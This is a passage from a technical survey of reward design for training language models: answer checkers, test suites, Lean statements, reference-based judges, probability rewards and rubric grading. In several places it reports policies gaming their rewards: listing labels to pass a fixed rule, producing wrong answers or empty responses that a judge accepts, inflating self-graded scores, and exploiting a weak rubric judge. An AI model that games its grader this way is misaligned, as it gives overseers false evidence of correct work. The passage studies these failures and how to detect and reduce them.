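However, much of the gain came from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues had built from answers that are hard to check. The first policy rose from 58.6% to 68.7% on it. On the other three benchmarks, the two policies gained only 0.2 and 1.6 points on average. The rule-based checker graded those three, which may hide part of the improvement. But the training questions were ones where that checker had rejected correct answers, so the gain on an ordinary dataset could be smaller.

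A developer could avoid the problem by training only on questions with simple numerical answers. When Xu and colleagues trained the first policy this way, its average accuracy was 49.2%. Training on the harder-to-check questions gave 51.8% with the rules alone and 54.5% with the second stage. The two sets of questions came from different sources, so ease of checking may not explain the whole difference, but the result gives no reason to discard questions because their answers are hard to match.

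Huang and colleagues added an off-the-shelf model of the same size as a second stage after Math-Verify and gained 2.3 points on average. Training took 25.7% longer, probably in part because the added model writes out its reasoning before each verdict. On general science, where the rules fail to recognize far more correct answers, a second stage with a different model gained 3.6 points.

The second stage can correct false negatives, but it can also add false positives. On one mathematics dataset, 30% of the rule-rejected answers that Huang and colleagues' off-the-shelf model would have accepted were wrong. The combined checker's precision was still 98.6%, because the rules had accepted most of the answers it passed. But when the policy cannot yet solve a prompt, there are no correct answers for the rules to accept, so any reward is probably a mistake by the second stage. A policy can also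 learn to produce wrong answers that the second model accepts. In one science run where this happened, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.4% before training to 35.9% after.

### Program tests

Test suites err mostly in the other direction, accepting wrong programs, because a program can do anything on cases the suite leaves out. Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of this problem. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval's programming problems 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, 15.3% of one group of samples passed the original tests but failed extended ones. Among larger tasks, at least 28.5% of those sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, have a patch that passes the tests but is known to be wrong.

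On inspection, only about half of the suspicious MBPP programs were wrong. The extended tests had failed the rest by mistake. Adding a test can catch more wrong programs, but it can also reject more correct ones, because the test itself may be wrong and a correct program has to pass them all. If each test independently has a 1% chance of failing a correct program, a suite of 50 tests will accept only about 60% (0.99⁵⁰) of correct programs.

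Tests written by language models tend to err by rejecting correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models wrote new tests to repair weak suites, and 61.9% of the time the tests wrongly rejected the reference patch. A test might, for example, require a particular error message for a company without current liabilities when the task never mentioned one. Running each new test on a known solution catches such errors before training. A repair procedure that ran its candidates in an isolated environment fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. But a test that accepts the known solution can still reject other correct ones, so it is worth trying several independently written solutions.

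Developers can remove many false positives by repairing only the worst test suites. In another experiment from the survey, researchers sampled 16 programs per task to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the expected false positives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies a similar idea to the checker by fuzzing it before training. Fuzzing means feeding the checker many unusual inputs and looking for wrong verdicts. The paper warns that a checker that runs only the visible tests can reward code that does not do the task.

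Models can write reliable checkers when what is being checked is narrow enough. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote checkers that decide whether a proposed counterexample to a mathematical statement is valid. One of the paper's authors judged 177 of the trained models' answers, 101 of them accepted by the checkers and 76 rejected, and found no wrong verdict caused by a faulty checker. With a sample of this size, up to about 3% of the acceptances could still be wrong, but that is far below the 61.9% failure rate for model-written tests. The checkers probably do better because a counterexample either meets the stated conditions or does not, whereas someone writing a program test has to anticipate solutions that nobody has written yet.

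### Formal proofs

A formal proof covers every case, so the weak point is the statement being proved. For example, a company whose current ratio is above 1 can raise it by using cash to pay off short-term debt. If the company in the example pays off 100 million, its ratio rises from 482/322 = 1.50 to 382/222 = 1.72. If someone translates this claim into Lean but leaves out the condition that the ratio is above 1, the formal statement is false, because the same payment would lower a ratio below 1. No response can then earn the reward. If the translation contains contradictory conditions, anything can be proved from them, so the policy can earn full reward for a proof that has nothing to do with current ratios. Lean also defines division by zero as zero, so a company with no current liabilities would have a ratio of zero, the worst possible.

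In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched five widely used Lean benchmarks, and versions derived from them, for defects of this kind. Their automated checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were certified mechanically, for example with a counterexample to a supposed theorem. The other findings are less certain, so 4,833 is not a count of broken problems. Correcting some of the problems showed that the defects could raise or lower a model's reported score.

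The translation matters even more when a program has to produce it for every answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that turns each answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with at least 99% for Huang and colleagues' simple answer checkers. The two figures come from different problems, but they give reason to doubt that a stricter proof checker necessarily makes the whole reward more accurate.

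### Can a policy game a fixed rule?

Claims that rule-based rewards resist manipulation, or that a model cannot trick a compiler, are about whether the checker returns the right verdict. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), models satisfied a correct checker by listing labels instead of finding a rule. The models read descriptions of trains, some heading east and others west, and had to find a rule for the eastbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A list of the eastbound trains also passed the check, although it is useless for any new train.

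To tell lists from rules, Helff and colleagues also applied each answer to a copy of the task in which the trains and cars had new names. A list of the old names fails on the copy, while a rule about red cars still works. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave a list on 74% of the hardest tasks and found a real rule for only 3%. The full GPT-5 gave a list on just one of these tasks and found a rule for half, so a model may be more likely to give a list when it cannot solve the problem properly.

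None of the models trained without verifiable rewards took the shortcut. This comparison is suggestive, but Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Among the openly documented Olmo models, one version never took the shortcut, while its successor, which had the same kind of training for longer, took it 13 times in 1,000 tasks.

A training experiment provides more direct evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as the reward and the other with the renamed check. With the original check as the reward, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the renamed check levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near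 zero.

This is one pair of runs with a small model on one kind of puzzle, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but it does show that a policy can game a fixed rule. The labels were correct, so this was a specification error, and comparing labels more accurately would not have helped. The risk is lower when the reference allows only one answer, as with a ratio, and higher when many outputs fit the examples, as with rules and programs.

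Renaming works because it tests the answer on a case the policy could not have prepared for. A developer can test the current ratio in a similar way by asking for the formula as well as the number, then applying the formula to a second balance sheet the policy has not seen. A policy that reached 1.497 through two errors that cancel out would then usually fail.

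## Grading against a reference answer with a model

A program that compares text will reject a correct answer if its wording differs from the reference. For example, when the question is what changed a company's current ratio, the reference might be "a build-up of inventories" and the policy might write "unsold stock". A developer can instead have a judge model compare the answer with the reference, or use no judge and measure how probable the reference becomes after the policy's own reasoning.

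### A judge with the answer key

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained policies using a model that graded answers against a reference. The questions came from school mathematics and from college exams in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The exam questions were multiple-choice, but they removed the wrong options and kept the right one as the reference. By their count, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the exam questions have a single numerical answer that a rule can check.

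The judge receives the question, the reference and the last line of the response, and decides whether the two answers match. Its instructions are to reject anything unclear or incomplete. It never sees the earlier lines, so a persuasive argument there cannot affect its decision, but it also cannot detect faulty reasoning.

The main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 on both sets of questions (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This is some evidence against random errors, but the two models could make the same mistake. Because a judge of this size takes a lot of compute to run, Su and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts.

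In one set of runs, accuracy on mathematics was 58.5% after training with a rule-based reward, 61.6% with the large judge and 63.0% with the small one. On the exam questions it was 26.3%, 28.4% and 28.1%. The difference grew with more training data. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on the exam questions rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the small judge but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. The rule only tested whether the reference text appeared in the answer, so it was a weak baseline, and accuracy might not have fallen as soon with a better checker.

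These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Qwen2.5-72B also graded the final test. If a policy had learned to satisfy that judge, or the small judge trained to imitate it, its test score would reflect that as well as any real improvement.

### How often judges with references are wrong

VerifyBench, the benchmark on which Math-Verify did badly with free text, measures how often a grader with the reference answer correctly judges a single response. Yan and colleagues drew its questions from 41 sources, collected answers from 22 models, and had at least two people label each response.

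The best judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4o and 92.4% for Su and colleagues' large judge. Small judges did worse, and one with 1.7 billion parameters was right 81.1% of the time. Without the reference answer, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 78.9%. Accuracy also varied with the kind of answer. Text answers that require comparing meanings most need a judge, but GPT-4o was right on only 85.3% of them, compared with 93.3% of those that called for a specific string.

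Yan and colleagues report accuracy, not false-positive rates. But because their responses were evenly split between correct and incorrect, the false-positive and false-negative rates must add up to twice the error rate. For Qwen3-32B that sum is 8.4%, so it accepted at most 8.4% of the wrong answers, and about 4% if its errors were evenly divided between false positives and false negatives. The maximum is 13.7% for GPT-4o and 37.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. A developer with a strong judge can therefore expect a false-positive rate of a few percent on ordinary responses.

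Yan and colleagues built a harder set of 1,000 disputed responses, on which five strong judges had split three to two. Of these responses, 709 were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. The best judge, GPT-4o, scored 72.6%. Qwen2.5-72B made 376 mistakes. Only 291 of the responses were correct, so it must have accepted at least 85 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 12% or more. The set is somewhat unfair to Qwen2.5-72B, because its disagreements with the other four judges helped select the responses. Still, Yan and colleagues observed that larger judges were more likely to accept wrong answers.

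It is less worrying when a model grader disagrees with a rule-based one. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 gave opposite verdicts, and human labels matched o3's verdict in 94% of them. Those answers were matrices, sets and other objects that rules handle badly, and the comparison leaves out any errors that both graders made.

All of these figures come from responses by models that were not trained against the judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some judges, including strong ones, accept responses with no content, and a policy that learns to produce such responses can ruin a training run.

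### What a score of 0.7 means

A verdict of 1 or 0 doesn't show how close the decision was, so Su and colleagues tested a soft reward based on the judge's probabilities. The reward is the probability of "1" if the verdict is 1, and one minus the probability of "0" if the verdict is 0. When other words have almost no probability, the second value is also roughly the probability of "1".

On mathematics, soft and pass-or-fail rewards differed by less than a point in all six comparisons, across two judges and three training algorithms. Su and colleagues suggest that most of the judge's verdicts there were nearly certain, which made the two rewards almost identical. On the exam questions, the soft reward gained 1.9 to 3.9 points with two of the algorithms but lost 0.1 and 1.5 points with the third, so it may help on ambiguous answers, but not reliably.

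A soft reward removes the noise that comes from sampling the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge gives "1" (pass) a probability of 0.7. If the verdict is sampled, the response passes 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7. Using 0.7 as the reward gives the same average without the randomness, whether or not 0.7 accurately estimates the chance that the response is correct.

The score measures uncertainty only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of answers scored 0.7 should be right. A developer can test this by collecting 200 answers that the judge scored close to 0.7 and asking accountants to check them. If the judge is calibrated, about 140 will be right, and the count will rarely fall outside 127 to 153 by chance. If only 90 are right, the judge is overconfident, and these answers earn an average reward of 0.7 when the intended reward averages 0.45.

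Under GRPO, overstating every response's score by the same amount for a given prompt would do no harm, because subtracting the group's average removes the error. Errors do harm when they differ between kinds of answer. For example, the 200 answers might reuse the reference's words, while a second batch, phrased differently, scores 0.5 but is 60% right. The reward would then favor the first batch even though it is right less often, and training would teach the policy to imitate the reference's wording.

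A score can be calibrated without being useful. If 70% of all answers are right, a judge that gives every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A well-calibrated judge also estimates only whether the response matches the reference, so its score does not account for the chance that the reference is wrong.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also turn trivial differences into large ones. If seven responses score 0.99 and the eighth scores 0.97, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed and the others had passed. Using the raw probability as the reward doesn't prevent this, but a developer can skip such groups or penalize uncertain scores.

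### Scoring the reference instead of the answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, remove the judge altogether. In their method, VeriFree, the policy reads a question x and writes some reasoning z. The training program discards whatever answer the policy would have given, puts the reference y* in its place, and calculates how probable the policy considers it:

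$$R_{\text{VeriFree}} = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

This takes one pass through the policy and needs no second model in memory. The program has to make the cut at a token boundary, because otherwise it would score a token sequence that the policy would never produce.

When exactly one string counts as correct, this reward equals exact matching on average. Suppose that after some reasoning the policy would answer "inventories" with probability 0.6, "receivables" with 0.3 and "cash" with 0.1, and the reference is "inventories". An exact matcher pays 1 for the first answer and 0 for the others, so its average reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6. In general,

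$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

because the indicator 𝟏{y = y*} is 1 for the reference and 0 for everything else, which leaves a single term in the sum. VeriFree pays this average every time instead of 1 on some tries and 0 on others. Zhou and colleagues prove that its estimate of how to change the policy never varies more than the exact matcher's. The gain is of the same kind as with the soft reward, except that here the luck removed is in the policy's choice of answer and not in the judge's verdict.

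The equality fails when more than one answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 8/5, which equals 1.6. Suppose the reference is "8/5" and sound reasoning leads the policy to write "1.6" with probability 0.75 and "8/5" with probability 0.2. The policy is right 95% of the time but gets a reward of only 0.2. Worse reasoning that leads to "8/5" with probability 0.4, and otherwise to wrong answers, gets twice the reward. VeriFree also trains the policy directly on the reference, in proportion to the reward, so the policy may learn over time to write "8/5". That would narrow the gap by teaching the policy to write answers the way the reference does, which is harmless for fractions but less so for explanations.

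Zhou and colleagues limited the problem by training only on reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% when trained with VeriFree and 65.9% when trained with a judge. For two smaller models, the difference was half a percentage point or less. These results show that a policy can learn to reason without a judge, but they don't show how VeriFree handles paraphrases, because each MMLU-Pro answer is a single letter.

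### Averages and logarithms

VeriFree's reward multiplies the probabilities of the reference's tokens, so one unexpected word can bring it close to zero. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, illustrate this with two three-token references. If the token probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.006. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, although little has changed. RLPR uses the mean instead, which only moves from 0.54 to 0.55:

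$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i} p_i$$

Here |y*| is the number of tokens in the reference and pᵢ is the probability of each. RLPR then calculates the same score without any reasoning before the reference, calls it r′, and sets the reward to r − r′, or 0 if that is negative. The subtraction is meant to remove credit for references that are easy to guess from the question. Under GRPO the subtraction mostly cancels out, since r′ is the same for every response to a prompt. Its remaining effect is to give the same reward of 0 to all reasoning that makes the reference less likely than it would be with no reasoning. RLPR also drops prompts whose responses all get nearly the same reward, which avoids magnifying trivial differences.

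Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from a different goal. Their method, JEPO, tries to raise the logarithm of the reference's overall probability, averaged over all the reasoning the policy might write. Nobody can calculate that average exactly, and estimating its logarithm from samples introduces a bias. JEPO therefore maximizes a quantity that can never exceed it:

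$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over reasoning z. If half the reasoning gives the reference a probability of 0.9 and half gives it 0.1, the left side is log 0.5 = −0.69 and the right side is −1.20. The two sides are equal only if all the reasoning makes the reference equally likely. Averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm tightens the bound, and this generally improved the results in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

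The table compares the three rewards on invented probabilities for "a build-up of inventories", treated as five tokens. The RLPR column leaves out the subtraction.

| What the reasoning concludes | Token probabilities | VeriFree | RLPR | JEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories, in the reference's words | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.900 | −0.53 |
| Inventories, but the policy would write "unsold stock" | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.066 | 0.740 | −2.72 |
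| Receivables | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.724 | −4.33 |

All three give the correct paraphrase too little reward. VeriFree gives it about a ninth of the reward for the reference's own wording. RLPR penalizes it less, but gives the wrong cause almost as much reward as the paraphrase, because four of the five tokens are easy to predict once the sentence has begun. The mean works best when most of the reference's words carry information.

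Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 77,000 prompts from outside mathematics. The model averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, higher than the 52.6% with a rule-based reward, 52.0% with a specialized judge, and 49.4% with VeriFree. The last comparison is the least certain because Yu and colleagues had to rerun VeriFree on a base model that its designers had not used.

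The logarithm matters most for long references. If each token of a 200-token proof has a probability of 0.9, the whole proof has a probability of less than one in a billion, and VeriFree gives almost no reward. The logarithm of that probability is −21, which training can still improve. The logarithm also changes which reasoning gets the higher average reward. Suppose the policy's evidence favors inventories over receivables by 60 to 40. Under VeriFree, reasoning that commits to inventories and leaves receivables a probability of 0.01 averages 0.60, while reasoning that keeps the odds at 60 to 40 averages 0.52. Under JEPO, keeping the odds at 60 to 40 scores higher, −0.67 to −1.85, because the logarithm heavily penalizes ruling out what turns out to be the answer.

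Zhou and colleagues raise another objection to JEPO, that it trains the policy on the reference answer with full weight, however bad the reasoning was. If the reasoning concludes that there are seven apples and the reference is 6, JEPO still trains the policy to write 6, which teaches it to give answers that do not follow from its reasoning. VeriFree gives such cases little weight because the reference is improbable after that reasoning. The objection is sound for short answers, but the same small weights leave VeriFree without a signal on long ones.

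The two groups also disagree about whether JEPO matches training with verifiable rewards on mathematics. Tang and colleagues say it does, while Zhou and colleagues read the same work as showing that it consistently does worse. On proofs, where no checker was available for comparison, JEPO raised the probability that the policy assigned to held-out reference proofs. This is a weaker result than writing correct proofs, because a theorem can have many proofs and a policy can assign high probability to one without being able to produce it.

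### Many small checks from one long reference

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* that the probability methods had mostly been tested on answers of about ten words. For longer, open-ended responses, they return to rules but derive them from the reference. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer to each prompt should cover and picks out keywords for each point. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds these keywords in the response and compares their order with that in the reference. The score for a key point is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, divided by the number of keyword matches in whichever text has more.

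If the reference mentions inventories, current assets and the current ratio in that order, and the response mentions the current ratio first, followed by the other two, the longest shared sequence has two of the three keywords, so the score is 2/3. The content score is the average over all key points. To allow for different phrasing, Jiang and colleagues use three references per prompt and take the best match for each point. GPT-4o-mini also writes short programs that check style, such as length and formatting, and gives each a weight. The reward is the average of the content and style scores.

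After training with the new reward on 10,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.8 on five benchmarks of open-ended instructions, compared with 36.7 with RLPR, 37.3 with a learned reward model and 37.2 with GPT-4o-mini judging responses against checklists. Computing the new reward added less than 1% overhead to training. The gain is unlikely to come from style alone. Language models grade some of these benchmarks and may favor the style of the references, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, but the new reward also beat RLPR by 5.2 points on IFEval, where programs check whether a response follows its instructions.

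Jiang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, and the program does apply fixed rules to a fixed reference, but those rules don't always capture whether an answer is good. An answer that says "unsold stock" earns nothing for the keyword "inventories" unless one of the three references also says "unsold stock", while one that says "inventories did not drive the change" earns full credit for that keyword.

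## Grading by rubric and by overall judgment

When a question has no reference answer, such as whether the company's liquidity is adequate, the judge has to decide how good the response is. A developer can narrow that decision by writing a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) and asking the judge for a verdict on each criterion. Or the developer can ask for a single overall judgment.

### From criteria to a reward

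Each criterion in a rubric is a statement that is either true or false of a response. Its weight w is positive if the statement describes something good and negative if it describes something bad. The judge returns g = 1 if the statement is true and g = 0 if it is false. Mahmoud and colleagues define the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

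A response earns the weight of each good statement that is true of it and each bad statement that is not. The reward is the earned weight divided by the total weight, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The table applies a small rubric to two responses about the company.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the current ratio is 1.497, within 0.005 | +5 | true | true |
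| States that inventories account for most of the rise in current assets | +4 | true | true |
| States how much debt falls due within 90 days | +3 | false | true |
| Gives a cause for the inventory build-up that the company's filings do not mention | −4 | false | true |

Response A scores (5 + 4 + 4)/16 = 0.81, and response B scores (5 + 4 + 3)/16 = 0.75. If the last weight were −2, A would score 0.79 and B 0.86, and the policy would learn to imitate B, which contains the invented cause. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how many useful facts offset one fabrication.

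An empty response scores 4/16 = 0.25 because it contains nothing invented. This score does no harm under GRPO. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, instead subtracts the weight of each bad statement and divides by the sum of the positive weights only. That gives 0.75 for A, 0.67 for B and 0 for the empty response. Each of these scores equals (16R − 4)/12, so both methods give the same advantages.

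Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried two ways of combining the verdicts. The first was a weighted sum, with each criterion weighted by its label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. With the second method, the developer has no weights to tune but cannot tell which criterion lowered the score.

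They also point out that exact checking is a rubric with one criterion. If the only criterion is "matches the answer key" and its weight is 1, the formula returns 1 or 0, as an answer checker does. The same sum can therefore include verdicts from both programs and judges, but it has no term for how reliable each verdict is, so a judge's guess about the invented cause counts in the same way as a program's check of the ratio.

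### What training on rubrics gained

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with 7.5 criteria per prompt on average. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Training worked best when the judge combined the criteria itself. This version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, over training with a judge that gave a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

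The models that wrote the rubrics had seen reference answers, so some of the gain may come from the references. A smaller experiment on medical prompts separates the effect of the rubrics from that of the references.

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
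| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference or a rubric alone adds about eight points on HealthBench, and a rubric based on a reference adds twelve. But HealthBench grades by rubric, so these policies had been trained for that kind of test. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement because that test is multiple choice.

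### Separate items or one verdict

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues at Cohere (2026) tested whether it helps to split a prompt into separate requirements. They used prompts with constraints that a program could check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word, but did not use the program to calculate the reward. Instead, another model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A judge answered each one, and the reward was the share of yes answers.

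The policy's score on IFEval, which is graded by programs, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter judge. Training on the programs' verdicts gave 88.9%.

Less than half of that gain came from splitting the prompt. When the judge gave one overall verdict per response, the policy reached 80.8% with the smaller judge and 85.6% with the larger one. So the checklist added 3.4 points with the smaller judge and nothing with the larger one.

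Dash and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Averaging several verdicts cancels some of the judge's random errors, but it also gives partial credit to responses that fail. They found that the smaller model, as an overall judge, accepted 47.7% of the fully correct responses and rejected 66.2% of the others. Judging single items, it accepted 87.3% of those the response met and rejected 71.7% of the rest. The table gives the average squared difference between the reward and strict success (1 if the response meets all four of its requirements, otherwise 0), calculated from these rates assuming that errors on different items are independent.

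| Requirements met | One overall verdict | Checklist of four |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The checklist is much more accurate than a single verdict on correct responses but less accurate on near misses. Its errors on near misses matter less under GRPO, which only compares responses with each other. On average, the checklist gives correct responses 0.87 and near misses 0.73, while a single verdict gives them 0.48 and 0.34. The difference is about 0.14 in both cases, but the checklist scores vary only a little over a third as much, so the policy gets a clearer signal.

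The measured rates probably understate how good the overall verdicts were, because the programs check only the form of a response, while a judge can also object to its content. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, a judge might reject a list of science-fiction books because it includes *1984*. The programs would count that as an error by the judge.

Dash and colleagues also had the policy grade its own responses, which would remove the need for a separate judge. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Because the same parameters wrote and graded the responses, training could raise the reward by making the grader return yes more often. To prevent this, they trained the grader on labeled examples, took several verdicts per item, and penalized yes verdicts on responses that had failed. The best of these runs reached 77.0%, well below the result with a separate judge.

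### Writing criteria that two graders read alike

The choice of checklist had a large effect. With the 20-billion-parameter judge and 200 steps of training, the policy reached 75.1% using checklists it had written before training, 82.4% using a stronger model's checklists, and 85.9% using the true constraints.

When two people apply a criterion differently, its wording is often the reason. The table shows some typical faults.

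| Draft | Problem | Better |
|---|---|---|
| States the current ratio and compares it with last year's | Two claims in one | "States that the ratio is 1.497" and "States that last year's ratio was 1.335" |
| Discusses inventories | Any remark about inventories passes | "States that inventories rose by 45 million" |
| Mentions upcoming obligations, including debt due within 90 days | Unclear whether the debt is required | "States how much debt falls due within 90 days" |
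| Handles the restricted cash properly | The grader has to know what is proper | "States that 40 million of the cash is restricted" |

Mahmoud and colleagues instruct the judge that when a criterion says "such as", "for example" or "including", a response does not need to cover every example. A developer who uses "including" to list required items should therefore give each item its own criterion. Splitting a criterion in two doubles its weight in the sum unless the developer divides the original weight between the parts.

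A criterion should also make clear whether "true" is good or bad. One of Gunjal and colleagues' published medical pitfalls is true of a bad answer (the response does not mention a certain risk), while one of their science pitfalls is true of a good answer (the answer must not make a certain assumption). If a judge takes both literally, the reward will score one of them backwards, whichever sign it gives to pitfalls. In another experiment, removing the pitfalls from the rubrics left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a response will make, but confusion about signs may also have contributed.

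Consulting a reference while writing criteria helps because it supplies the facts they should state, and in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment it improved results by about four points. Someone still has to read the resulting rubric, because it can repeat errors in the prompt. One of Gunjal and colleagues' science prompts asks about "immulcifiers", presumably meaning emulsifiers, and the rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility.

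### How judge errors grow during training

Even with a well-written rubric, grades depend on the judge that applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time and the strong judge 92.1%.

Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

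$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three panel members reject the one with weight 3 and only one rejects the one with weight 2, the exploitation rate is 3/10.

On medical criteria, the rate rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one, with no upward trend. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one. The rise was about the same for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to small models.

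The trend in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level. Suppose a judge wrongly credits a random 5% of 1,000 equally weighted criteria at each checkpoint, while the policy actually meets 150 more. About 47 of the wrong credits will be new, so the exploitation rate will be 47/197 = 24% even though the policy has exploited nothing. Some of the 15% to 21% may also be the panel's error, since the strong judge did about as well as the panel members when compared with medical and science experts. A steady increase of 26 points is much harder to explain by such errors.

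HealthBench is a separate check that uses physicians' criteria and a different judge. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score ended at 31.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of judging failure:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. For example, it might give full credit for naming inventories when the criterion also asked for the amount.
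- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left out.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related statement or a mention of the general topic, such as "working capital changed" for "inventories rose by 45 million".

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. A language model sorted the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. They still support the advice to put one claim in each criterion, because in the largest group of errors (32.9%), the criterion joined two requirements and the judge checked only one.

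A panel of leading models is expensive to consult during training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric and without it. The signal, which they call the self-internalization gap, is the average difference per token:

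$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, \text{rubric})\big] / |o|$$

Here x is the prompt, o is the response and |o| is its length in tokens. Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to produce without the rubric the responses it would produce with it. In all four main runs, Δ followed the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

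Δ measures only whether the policy is learning to follow the rubric, so a policy that perfectly learns a rubric with the wrong criteria will still have an excellent Δ.

### What a stronger judge did not fix

This happened in the medical run with the strong judge. Δ kept improving, and panel judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but those without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7.

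| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

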